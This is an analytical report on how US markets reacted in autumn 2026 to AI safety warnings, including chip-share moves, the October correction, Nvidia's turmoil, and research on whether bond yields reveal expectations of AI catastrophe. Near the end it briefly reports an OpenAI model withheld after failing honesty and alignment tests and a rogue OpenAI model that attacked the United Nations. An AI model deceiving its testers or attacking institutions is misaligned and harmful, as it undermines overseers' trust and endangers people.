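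Over the whole week, Allstate lost 8.9%, the cable company Charter Communications 12% and the gym chain Planet Fitness 14%, according to Dong. Each depends on inertia in its own way:

- **Allstate** sells car and home insurance, which many people renew every year without checking other offers.
- **Charter** sells internet and television subscriptions. Customers who haggle or threaten to leave can often get a discount, and an agent could haggle for everyone.
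- **Planet Fitness** sells cheap memberships, and gyms usually have many members who rarely come.

A gym might have 1,000 members who each pay $15 a month, 400 of whom never visit. If agents persuade half of those 400 to cancel, the gym loses 20% of its revenue but saves almost nothing, because those members weren't using its equipment.

Banks and brokerages have a similar problem with savings. They pay little interest on money that customers leave in ordinary accounts, and lend or invest it at a higher rate. An agent could move that money somewhere it earns more.

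These fears are reasonable, but nobody had yet reported that customers were leaving in unusual numbers. Companies can also respond by making it harder for agents to log in or by offering lower prices to customers who use agents. The selling resembled February's sell-off in software shares. Within eight days, some investors had sold shares because AI might improve too slowly, and others because it could already handle tasks such as canceling a gym membership.

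### Did the rebound add $3 trillion?

Dong, drawing on Bloomberg, reported that Nasdaq 100 companies regained $3 trillion of market value between the 15 September low and 25 September. This is about five times the $600 billion they had lost in two days.

The figure looks too high. The companies were worth roughly $40 trillion before the fall and $39.4 trillion after it, so a gain of $3 trillion would have been:

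$3 trillion ÷ $39.4 trillion = 7.6%

The Nasdaq 100 had risen 6.2% from 28,938 by the close on Tuesday 22 September, a gain of about $2.4 trillion. By Friday's close the gain was roughly 5.4%, or about $2.1 trillion. A 7.6% rise would have taken the index to about 31,140, but its high on Tuesday was 30,770, and the Composite slipped during the rest of the week.

The $40 trillion total is an estimate, but later trading supports it. 凤凰网科技's *美股AI板块遭抛售* (2026), a Chinese-language report, put the loss at about $2.5 trillion when the index fell 6.4% on 5 November, which implies a total of about $39 trillion.

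The index trims the weights of its largest members, which may explain part of the gap. By Monday 21 September, Nvidia had risen about 7% from its 15 September close, while the index had risen 5.3%. Bloomberg may also have measured from the lowest point during trading on 15 September rather than from the close. Together, these effects would probably explain only some of the gap, so $2 trillion to $2.5 trillion is a safer estimate.

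Even so, the companies gained about four times what they had lost. The index passed its level before the fall, about 29,368, on Thursday 17 September and kept rising, so most of the rally reflected new optimism rather than a decision that the warnings didn't matter. By 22 September the index had gained 1,794 points from its low. About 706 of those points, roughly 40%, came before Meta's jump on Monday, and the other 1,088 came on Monday and Tuesday.

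### Was Nvidia cheap?

Some investors thought AI shares had become good value. Nvidia's forward price-earnings ratio (its share price divided by the profit per share that analysts expect over the next 12 months) had recently dropped below 17. This was its lowest in more than ten years and half its 2025 peak, according to Dong.

At a ratio of 17, an investor pays $17 for each dollar of next year's expected profit. Nvidia's market value of $5.08 trillion on 14 September would imply an expected profit of about $300 billion. If profits never grew, the investor's return would be 1 ÷ 17, or 5.9% a year. The US government was paying about 5% on ten-year bonds, so shareholders were getting less than one percentage point more for taking the risk, plus any profit growth.

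JoAnne Feeney of Advisors Capital Management, which held Nvidia and Broadcom, argued that nobody had to believe in five more years of rapid growth to own such shares at these prices. She thought investors might be about to rediscover the main suppliers of AI infrastructure.

The argument depends on the profit forecasts. If Nvidia earned a third less than analysts expected, a buyer who paid 17 times forecast earnings would have paid 25.5 times actual earnings. A low ratio can mean a share is a bargain, or that investors don't believe the forecast. For Nvidia it was probably some of both, since the warnings of 12 September had just given investors another reason to worry about its orders.

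Daniel Pilling, a portfolio manager at Sands Capital Management, was more cautious than Feeney. He said his firm treated its AI holdings with great humility because nobody knew where the technology was heading, and that the mood was more worried than in May and June. Nancy Tengler, who runs Laffer Tengler Investments, found that worry reassuring because the dotcom bubble of the late 1990s was a time of mania.

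### The last days of September

The AI companies continued to raise safety concerns. On 23 September, New York time, Dong's outlet, 华尔街见闻, reported that Anthropic would slow its own AI development for safety reasons. A few hours later it reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had jointly called for a slowdown and international coordination. This arguably went further than Amodei's essay, yet the Composite lost only about 0.7% between Tuesday's close and Friday's. The AI news may not have caused even that small decline, because President Trump and Xi Jinping were also due to meet in Washington that Thursday.

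Shares fell again on Monday 28 September. Oil prices and bond yields rose, and bad news about AI hurt technology shares in particular, according to *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX.

Investors then waited for Micron's quarterly results, due after the close on Wednesday 30 September. Memory makers can tell early whether the AI build-out is slowing, because memory prices react quickly when orders weaken. US shares rose on Thursday, and the technology indexes set new records on Friday 2 October. Micron's report evidently did not frighten buyers away, but Friday's records are poor evidence that it impressed them. *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026), another dpa-AFX report, attributed the records to disappointing jobs figures, which made further rate rises seem less likely.

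### "From fear to greed"

The Business Times ran Bloomberg's account of these two weeks under a headline about sentiment lurching "from fear to greed". Tengler was milder in the article: "This has been a narrative market and the narrative changes every other week."

The Nasdaq 100 lost 1.5% in the two days after the essay, and more S&P 500 companies rose than fell on the first day, so "fear" is a strong word for the reaction. The VIX, which traders often call the fear index, uses option prices to estimate how much investors expect the S&P 500 to swing over the next 30 days. It reached an eight-month high of 28.36 on 5 November, so it must have been lower throughout September. The VIX is an annual figure, and dividing it by about 16 gives the typical daily move that investors expect. In September, they therefore expected daily moves of less than about 1.8%.

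The Nasdaq 100 had been more volatile in June. It fell 4.8% on 5 June alone and moved by at least 1% on each of the five trading days up to the middle of the month, according to Bu Shuqing's (卜) *科技股“一念天堂一念地狱”* (2026). That matched the longest such run since August 2024. A rough gauge by the firm 22V Research of how quickly investors switch between fear and greed was higher than 94% of its past readings. From 14 to 22 September, the index moved by 1% or more on only two of the seven trading days, and it rose on both.

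"Greed" fits even less well. Investors were paying less for each dollar of Nvidia's expected profit than at almost any time in the past decade, and chip shares as a group were still well below their June peak, although Meta, Arm and Intel had made very large gains.

Broad measures of investor mood are also a poor guide to this episode, because they would mix feelings about AI with worry about oil and reactions to the Federal Reserve. CNN's Fear and Greed Index, for example, combines seven indicators of the US market, including the VIX, into a score from 0 to 100. The S&P 500 and the Dow had their clearest fall on 16 September in response to the Federal Reserve, but chip shares rose that day.

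## Did the recovery last?

The Nasdaq 100 kept rising for two weeks after its September record, then fell much further than it had in September. It closed at 31,224.47 on Tuesday 6 October, 6.3% above its last close before Amodei's essay. On Monday 7 December it closed at 26,454.18, 15% below the October record and 10% below its level before the essay.

| Date in 2026 | Nasdaq 100 | Below the 6 October record |
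|---|---|---|
| 6 October, close | 31,224.47 | |
| 15 October, during trading | 29,643 | 5.1% |
| 30 October, close | about 28,390 (estimate) | 9.1% |
| 2 November, close | 27,989.82 | 10.4% |
| 11 November | about 28,450 | 8.9% |
| 20 November | about 25,240 | 19.2% |
| 30 November, close | 27,065.43 | 13.3% |
| 4 December, close | about 26,895 (estimate) | 13.9% |
| 7 December, close | 26,454.18 | 15.3% |

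The estimates are calculated from the next trading day's close and percentage change. The levels for 11 and 20 November are unofficial quotes that the financial site 24/7 Wall St. showed beside Ehsan's *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022* (2026) and South's *Nvidia's Worst Losing Streak Since 2008 Now Has an SEC Problem* (2026), so they may differ slightly from the official closes.

### Interest rates and debt in mid-October

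Steadier oil prices and lower bond yields helped shares reach a record on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026). Traders had also become less sure that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates again soon.

The next day, the SOX chip index began its longest losing streak since October 2008. It fell on all eight trading days from 7 to 16 October and lost about 15.7% in total, The Straits Times' *Nasdaq climbs as US chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back* (2026) reported. Investors feared that higher interest rates would hold back spending on AI infrastructure, and they grew more uneasy about how companies would finance it.

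CoreWeave, the neocloud, lost more than a quarter of its value in the week to 16 October because investors worried about its $50 billion of debt. A one-percentage-point rise in its interest rate would eventually cost it an extra $500 million a year. The hyperscalers are much richer, but they were borrowing heavily too. EconoTimes' *Nasdaq 100 Logs October Slide as Chip and AI Stocks Weaken* (2026) cited International Monetary Fund figures showing that large cloud and data centre operators accounted for 10% of the relatively safe investment-grade bonds that companies worldwide had issued by July 2026, up from less than 1% at the end of 2024.

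The Nasdaq 100 fell 2% on Wednesday 14 October and was down another 1%, at 29,643, at one point on Thursday, according to *Nasdaq 100 -1%* (2026). That was about 4% below the previous Friday's close. CNA's *Nasdaq slides to near one-month low as AI rout deepens* (2026), published around midday Thursday in New York, blamed that day's selling on interest rates and new data pointing to growing price pressures. Shares evidently recovered later in the day, because dpa-AFX's report on Friday's renewed fall in technology shares described Thursday as a breather. The report gave runaway financing costs as the main fear.

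The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite both had their worst week since late June. The Composite ended the week at 26,140, which was 193 points below its close on 11 September. Within eight trading days of setting its record, it had lost all its gains since the essay.

The SOX index of chip shares rebounded 1.6% on Monday 19 October. Michael James, a trader at Rosenblatt Securities, said nothing had changed since Friday "other than nothing bad happened over the weekend". The Nasdaq Composite also gained, but more Nasdaq-listed shares fell than rose, so the gain came from a few very large companies. One was Amazon, which rose 5% after Morgan Stanley named it a top pick.

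### Too much spending, not too little

On Thursday 22 October the Nasdaq had its largest daily loss since June, according to ntv's *KI-Sorgen setzen dem Nasdaq zu* (2026), which blamed fear of a costly AI arms race. Bond yields fell markedly the same day, so higher interest rates can't explain the drop.

Daily Pioneer's *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion market value wipeout amid AI spending concerns* (2026) reported that Meta, Alphabet and Amazon all raised their spending plans that month. Investors sold chip shares even though these companies, the chipmakers' biggest customers, planned to build more. In September, investors had sold chip shares because AI companies might build less.

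These reactions are compatible because a chipmaker's value depends on many years of orders. If customers borrow to buy more chips this year and the data centres then earn too little to repay the loans, the customers will have to cut back later. Investors who expect that have good reason to value a chipmaker less even while its orders are growing.

Poor results from Amazon and Intel set off the next big fall, on Friday 30 October. The SOX fell 7.2%. The Nasdaq 100 was down 3% at one point, according to *NASDAQ 100 noch nicht in der Korrektur, aber nähert sich ihr* (2026), whose title translates as "Nasdaq 100 not yet in a correction, but approaching one". EconoTimes reported the same day that the index had already fallen 10% from its October high, the threshold for a correction. Both reports were defensible, because the index crossed that threshold during trading and then recovered, as Ehsan's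 *The Nasdaq 100 Briefly Fell Into a Correction* (2026) explained. A close at or below 28,102 would have counted as a correction, but the index finished at about 28,390.

The Nasdaq 100 fell into a correction on Monday 2 November, closing at 27,989.82. MarketWatch's *Nasdaq-100 tumbles into its third correction this year as AI worries mount* (2026) counted earlier corrections in March and July. The Composite was still only 8.8% below its peak. Steve Sosnick, chief strategist at Interactive Brokers, told MarketWatch that investors used to assume all AI spending was money well spent, but now doubted whether the borrowing behind it would be adequately repaid. He added that many investors already had most of their money in technology shares, leaving them little cash to buy more after a fall. This may partly explain why bargain hunters, who had reversed September's losses within days, were much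 less effective in October.

Oil prices did not explain the weakness in technology shares either. Crude fell on 2 November on hopes of peace talks with Iran, which should have lifted the shares, but they failed to hold an early gain. Econbrowser's *Nasdaq Correction* (2026) quoted Dave Mazza of Roundhill Financial, who thought this showed "how little conviction is left". Intel, one of the biggest gainers in September's rally, fell another 8.8% that day, leaving it 57% below its June record.

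### The midterm elections

The worst day of the autumn up to that point was Thursday 5 November, and its cause was much closer to September's. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, along with governorships in several states that host many data centres. Shares rallied on Wednesday, then fell sharply on Thursday as investors began to expect politicians to slow the building of data centres. Almazora (2026) noted in *Markets plunge* that Senator Bernie Sanders had called for a national moratorium on data centres. The Nasdaq 100 was down about 5.2% that afternoon, more than six times its loss for the whole of 14 September.

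Investors again treated companies that sell equipment very differently from those that buy it. The table compares the afternoon prices in Almazora's report with those of 14 September.

| | 14 September | 5 November, afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| SOX chip index | almost −6% (late morning) | nearly −10% |
| Nvidia | −3.4% (close) | −9% |
| Broadcom | −4.8% (close) | −9% |
| Oracle | about −4% (late morning) | −8% |
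| Amazon | −1.6% (late morning) | −1.7% |
| Alphabet | almost +2% (late morning) | −1% |
| Meta | +1.4% (late morning) | −3.8% |

CoreWeave and two other neoclouds, Nebius and Iren, fell by 13% to 17%. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon did better than the Nasdaq 100, but none rose. Part of the difference from September is that investors were selling nearly everything, as every sector of the S&P 500 fell. A legal limit on building is also worse for a hyperscaler than a voluntary slowdown, because a moratorium would stop good projects as well as the least promising ones, which a company could choose to cancel on its own.

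The split was much harder to see in late October, when Amazon's own results helped start the selling. Luria's September argument that hyperscalers can benefit from a slowdown explains the difference, because it applies when investors expect them to spend less, and in October they had just promised to spend more.

The panic faded quickly. By Wednesday 11 November the S&P 500 had recovered nearly all of its loss, and the Nasdaq Composite gained 1.6% that day, according to *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%* (Choe, 2026). CoreWeave jumped 24.7%. Even a gain of that size would not have made up for its worst week in October, because a share that loses 25% has to rise 33% to recover.

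### Nvidia's results

Nvidia missed much of this rebound. Ehsan reported on 11 November that its shares had just had their worst five days since 2022. The company's board was investigating its chief executive, Jensen Huang, a report had described billions of dollars' worth of its chips reaching China, and inflation figures had been high. Huang lost his job on 12 November.

Five days later Nvidia published its results for the quarter that ended in late October. Revenue was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, with about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Net income was $65.3 billion.

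These figures show no sign that demand for AI chips had slowed, but they are weak evidence of how the September warnings affected it. Only about six weeks of the quarter came after the essay, and customers order such chips months in advance. The spending plans of Meta, Alphabet and Amazon are better evidence, because the companies set them after the warnings, and all three raised them.

But Nvidia's shares kept falling. On 20 November they were down 3.7% during trading and had lost more than 29% since the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026). South listed a reported investigation by the US financial regulator and a subpoena from California among the new problems. The Nasdaq 100 dropped more than 4% that day to around 25,240, erasing nearly all of its gain for the year. Tangermann's *Nvidia Stock Has Now Fallen*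 (2026) called this a bear market, a term investors usually keep for a fall of 20%, but on the available figures the Nasdaq 100 had fallen slightly less than that.

On Monday 23 November, news emerged that President Trump had ordered Huang's reinstatement and that the board had complied. Nvidia gained almost $1 trillion of market value in a day, well over the $600 billion that the companies in the Nasdaq 100 together lost after the September warnings. By Wednesday its shares had dropped again, to about $142, a third below their close on 14 September.

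At that price Nvidia was worth roughly $3.4 trillion, or 13 times its latest quarterly profit, annualized. Investors paying so little for a company whose revenue had just doubled must have doubted that its profits would last. The scandal gave them a reason to doubt Nvidia in particular, so its share price is weak evidence of whether customers wanted fewer AI chips.

### A weak start to December

Technology shares rallied at the end of November, and the Nasdaq 100 closed the month at 27,065.43. By 2 December investors were moving money out of technology and into health care, and the 10-year Treasury yield was back at 5.08%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026).

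Two reports drove down AI shares on Friday 4 December. One said that Nvidia would probably file its quarterly report late, and the other that OpenAI was behind its own revenue targets, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). OpenAI's revenue was about $50 billion a year at the end of November, nearly 20% less than planned, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). The shortfall bears more directly on chip demand than Huang's troubles do, because OpenAI pays for computing power partly out of its revenue. Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, fell to its lowest price in more than three years. AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia each lost about 8% and CoreWeave 12.2%, while the Dow fell only 0.76%.

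The Nasdaq 100 lost 2.6% that Friday and another 1.64% on Monday 7 December. Nvidia fell 5.6% that Monday, and Tesla fell 10.4% after its merger talks with SpaceX ended. The Federal Reserve was expected to raise its rate again that Wednesday. Jochen Stanzl, an analyst at Consorsbank, said in *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* that the Fed's tough stance was speeding up the fall in AI shares because it made the AI build-out, which was increasingly financed by debt, more expensive.

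### Did anyone blame the September warnings?

The autumn fall was a different kind of event from September's.

| | September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the Nasdaq 100 | 1.5% | 10.4% |
| Period | two trading days, to 15 September | 19 trading days, to 2 November |
| CoreWeave | down more than 9% in two days | down more than 25% in one week |
| Hyperscalers | several rose on the first day | Amazon's results helped cause the fall |
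| Main worry | AI companies might build less | they might not earn back what they borrow |

Neither the essay nor AI safety is mentioned in MarketWatch's account of the correction, the Straits Times report on the mid-October rout, or Almazora's report on the plunge after the elections. The closest reference came before the fall began, when dpa-AFX described the week to 2 October, which ended with a record, as shaped by debate over the pace of AI development. Warnings about AI did shake the Nasdaq on 3 December, according to *US-Schluss* (2026), but these were new warnings about security that involved the US National Security Agency.

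The essay could still have contributed indirectly. Tangermann noted that candidates from both parties had won on anti-AI platforms, and public warnings from the heads of the AI companies may have helped them. But Gallup had found strong opposition to data centres in its March poll, six months before Amodei published his essay.

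## Do the price moves show what investors believe about catastrophic AI risk?

Investors who sold chip shares on 14 September seem to have expected AI development to slow down. Their trades are very weak evidence of whether they thought AI might cause a catastrophe. Roytburg's article that morning had the phrase "AI doomsday trade" in its headline, but it was mostly about who would spend less on data centres.

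### A slowdown or a catastrophe?

Amodei's essay gave investors two possible reasons to sell AI shares. AI companies might develop new models more slowly and order less from their suppliers. Or AI might be more dangerous than investors had thought, which would threaten nearly every company.

| Shares | If investors expected a slowdown | If investors expected a catastrophe | Monday 14 September |
|---|---|---|---|
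| Chipmakers and their suppliers | fall | fall | fell |
| Hyperscalers | rise, or fall less | fall | mostly rose |
| Software makers | rise | fall | rose |
| Health companies | little change | fall | rose |

The fall in chip shares fits either belief, but the other gains only fit a slowdown.

Investors could have taken the warning seriously and still kept the same overall estimate of the risk. The essay said the danger was close, but it also made precautions more likely. An investor could have decided that AI was more dangerous than it had seemed, but that the companies would now handle it better.

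Share prices could also reflect the risk of a catastrophe that people survive, such as the hijacking of the internet that Amodei feared, but the effect would be hard to see. Suppose such an attack would cost the Nasdaq 100 companies $500 billion, and the essay made investors think it 10 percentage points more likely. The expected loss would rise by $50 billion, or about 0.1% of the companies' $40 trillion market value. The index often moves several times that much in a day.

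### Why nobody can collect on extinction

Suppose an investor who fears human extinction sells a share for $100 and puts the money in the bank. If humanity dies out, the money will be as useless as the share, and if it survives, the investor will have missed whatever the share would have earned. A short seller, who borrows shares and sells them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply, has the same problem, because nobody would be alive to spend the profit after an extinction.

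Suppose a share would be worth $80 today and a bond $50 if survival were certain, and both pay out on the same future date. A 10% chance of extinction before then lowers their values to $72 and $45, so the share is still worth 1.6 times as much as the bond. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) proves that, in general, the relative price of two assets that pay out on the same date depends only on what investors expect in futures where money still matters. Fear of extinction is therefore a poor reason to sell Nvidia and buy Autodesk, which is roughly what investors did on Monday.

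Such fear should still lower the price of almost everything that pays out in the distant future, because people would rather spend their money while they can. A share that pays $4 a year forever is worth $100 at a discount rate of 4%. An extra extinction risk of 0.1% a year raises the discount rate to 4.1% and lowers the share's value to $97.56, a fall of 2.4%. The S&P 500 lost less than 0.5% on Monday, and most of its stocks rose.

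Investors can, however, make money from other people's fear of a catastrophe. Someone who expects a panic about AI can sell before it starts and buy back at lower prices afterwards, before any catastrophe happens. Fear could therefore push share prices down for a while, even though nobody could profit from the catastrophe itself.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives further reasons to distrust share prices as a guide to what investors expect from AI. The company that builds the most powerful AI may not have listed shares, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had them in September. A government might seize that company's profits, or the company might have promised to give them away. Share prices could even fall because investors expect an AI boom, since fast growth raises interest rates as well as profits, and higher rates make distant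 profits worth less today.

### The interest-rate argument

Chow and his co-authors think real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, are a better gauge. People who doubt that they will be alive in 20 years have less reason to save for that time and more reason to borrow. When fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, interest rates rise. In its simplest form, the relationship is:

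r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the yearly growth in people's consumption. ρ (rho) measures how heavily people discount the future and includes the yearly risk of extinction. σ (sigma) measures how willing people are to move their spending from one year to another when interest rates change.

In the paper's example, ρ is 1%, g is 1% and σ is 1, so the real interest rate is 2%. A 1% yearly risk of extinction raises ρ to 2% and the interest rate to about 3%. A lender who used to want $102 next year for $100 today now has a 99% chance of being alive to receive it, and therefore asks for $102 ÷ 0.99 = $103.03, which is also about 3% interest.

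A risk of 1% a year adds up to about 10% over ten years and 26% over thirty. Amodei has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 25%, without giving a time frame. If he meant extinction within 20 years, that would be a risk of roughly 0.5% to 1.4% a year. If investors generally agreed with him, 20-year real interest rates should be about 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points higher.

An AI boom would also raise interest rates, because people who expect to be much richer later have little reason to save now. With growth of 30% a year, the same formula gives a real interest rate of 31%. A high rate could therefore mean that investors expect either a boom or a catastrophe, while a low rate is evidence that they expect neither. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument online in January 2023, real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either AI that powerful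 was decades away or markets were badly wrong about it.

Several studies of individuals that Chow and colleagues collected suggest that people save less when they expect to die sooner. In Malawi, people saved more and invested more in education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But these people expected the rest of the world to carry on. The evidence on shared dangers is much weaker. It consists mainly of correlations between saving and fear of nuclear war, one of them from a survey of 431 Americans.

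Fear could also make people save more, if they expect a terrible decade but hope to survive it. A fuller version of the formula allows for this by subtracting a term for uncertainty about future consumption. With σ at 1, this term would offset the effect of a 1% yearly extinction risk if the standard deviation of consumption growth were about 14 percentage points a year. That would be extraordinary uncertainty, but powerful AI might justify it.

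Maresca (2026), in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, disputes the other half of the argument, that a boom must raise rates. In Maresca's model, AI that automates most human labour raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls near zero. The gains go mainly to people who own risky assets such as shares, while those who rely on wages face a poorer future and want safe savings. If this is right, low interest rates don't show that investors expect little from AI. An unequal boom could also lower rates enough to hide any increase caused by fear of extinction.

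### Bond yields around new AI models

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, looked for such beliefs in the market for US government bonds. They compared yields 15 trading days before and 15 trading days after each of 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 when leading AI labs released major models. They then drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same period to see how often chance produced an equally large change.

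Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average. For bonds of 10 to 30 years, chance alone would produce such a result only about 2% to 3% of the time. Under the interest-rate argument, yields would have risen if each new model had made investors expect either a boom or extinction sooner. In the simplest model, the fall means that investors had come to expect slower growth or to think extreme outcomes were less likely. Extreme outcomes include both extinction and a world of such plenty that money stops mattering, because the two affect bond prices in the same way.

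The July 2026 revision, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, extends the study to 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases using forecasts from the website Metaculus, where the expected date for general AI moved closer around 17 releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares showed a clear pattern around either group, which is another reason not to expect share prices to show much about what investors believe.

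A fading fear of extinction is unlikely to have caused all of this. In the model, that would require the yearly probability of an extreme outcome to fall by about 0.1 percentage points with each release, or 2.9 points over all 30 releases. Investors would have had to start out believing the risk was at least 2.9% a year, which implies a chance of nearly 60% over 30 years. Ordinary bonds also rose in price relative to inflation-protected bonds with the same payment date. As the share and bond example showed, a change in extinction risk can't cause that by itself.

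Yields could also fall without investors thinking about extinction. Good news about AI makes wealthy people wealthier, and they save much of what they gain, which pushes rates down. Faster growth could also make the US government more likely to repay its debts, although the cost of insuring against a US default showed no strong pattern around the releases. The evidence also has limits, because the fall in yields across all 30 releases was no longer statistically significant when Andrews and Farboodi widened the window to 30 trading days on each side and corrected for testing many bonds at once.

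The study suggests that government bond investors pay attention to AI. But it took dozens of releases to detect a change of about a tenth of a percentage point, so the effect of a single weekend's news is unlikely to be detectable.

### Treasury yields after the essay

The yield on the ordinary 10-year Treasury note rose by 0.08 percentage points over the two days after the essay, to 5.04%. If the whole increase came from a new fear of extinction and nothing else changed, it would mean investors saw an added risk of 0.08% a year, or about 0.8% over ten years.

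Most of the price movement probably had nothing to do with extinction risk. Oil prices rose on both days, and Choe reported that worries about government debt had also been pushing up long-term yields.

Ordinary yields are a poor measure for this purpose because they include compensation for expected inflation. Subtracting August's inflation rate of 3.4% from Tuesday's yield gives a real rate of about 1.6%. But if investors expected inflation to average 2.5% over the next ten years, the real rate was about 2.5%. The difference is almost as large as the effect of a 1% yearly extinction risk. Chow and his co-authors therefore prefer Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), whose payments rise with consumer prices.

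Even TIPS yields couldn't isolate a fear of extinction in those three trading days. They exclude most of the inflation that expensive oil causes, but they still reflect the Federal Reserve's response to it. Investors expected the Fed to raise its interest rate that Wednesday, and any hint of further increases would lift real yields too. The essay itself could have pushed yields in both directions. If it lowered expected growth by 0.1 percentage points a year and raised the yearly risk of extinction by 0.1 points, the two effects would cancel out in the simple formula with σ at 1.

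Yields kept rising after that. On 6 October the 10-year yield fell during the day, but only to 5.28%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite both closed at records that day. Investors who expected a boom might well accept both high yields and high share prices, while a growing fear of extinction should have hurt shares. The Fed's September rate increase and expensive oil are simpler explanations for the yields.

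### How shares reacted to later news

If chip shares fell on 14 September because investors expected a slowdown, further signs of one should have hurt them again. Mostly they didn't.

News broke on Monday 28 September that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Shares had already fallen that day, with the Composite down about 0.8%, but Dittman (2026), in *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI*, linked the decline to the war with Iran and to a different AI story, about a rogue OpenAI model that had attacked the United Nations.

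The Composite lost only 0.09% on Tuesday, the first full trading day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. Investors could also consider a leaked draft of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, which explicitly warned that advanced AI could pose existential risks to humanity, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower amid AI safety concerns, poor economic data* (2026). Anthropic sought a valuation of up to $2 trillion in the same document.

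A flat index can hide large moves in opposite directions, as it partly did on 14 September. But this time energy and materials were the weakest sectors, whereas technology had been the weakest on the 14th. Xinhua also blamed poor economic data, including the lowest consumer confidence since 2014. The German news agency dpa-AFX, in *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss*, attributed investors' caution to Friday's jobs report and the lack of progress in peace talks.

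OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was weak evidence of a slowdown. The company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, and a spokesperson said more models were coming, according to 金融界's *开发者大会前夕生变 OpenAI因安全标准未达标暂不发布GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026). Training the shelved model had already used computing power, and fixing it might take more.

By 6 October the Composite was 3% higher than on 29 September. AMD's shares had reached a new high, and Nvidia's market value was approaching $6 trillion. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said demand for computing power still exceeded supply.

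OpenAI also paused the training of its most capable models in late September. No actual halt had followed Amodei's essay by the time shares fell. But investors could react to OpenAI's pause only once they knew about it, so the record closes on 21 and 22 September don't show that they would ignore such a pause.

Amodei's second essay, on rules for AI, came out on Monday 30 November. The Nasdaq 100 rose about 2% from that day's close to Thursday's. Friday's sharp fall followed the bad news about Nvidia and OpenAI.

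Investors probably reacted so little to the later news because they had stopped believing that warnings and delayed releases would reduce chip orders. Share prices may instead have already allowed for a slowdown, but then Nvidia's shares should have stayed below their level before the first essay, and they had passed it by 17 September. Investors quickly sold again on 5 November, when they feared that newly elected politicians might restrict data centre construction. Unlike Amodei, those politicians might have the power to stop it.
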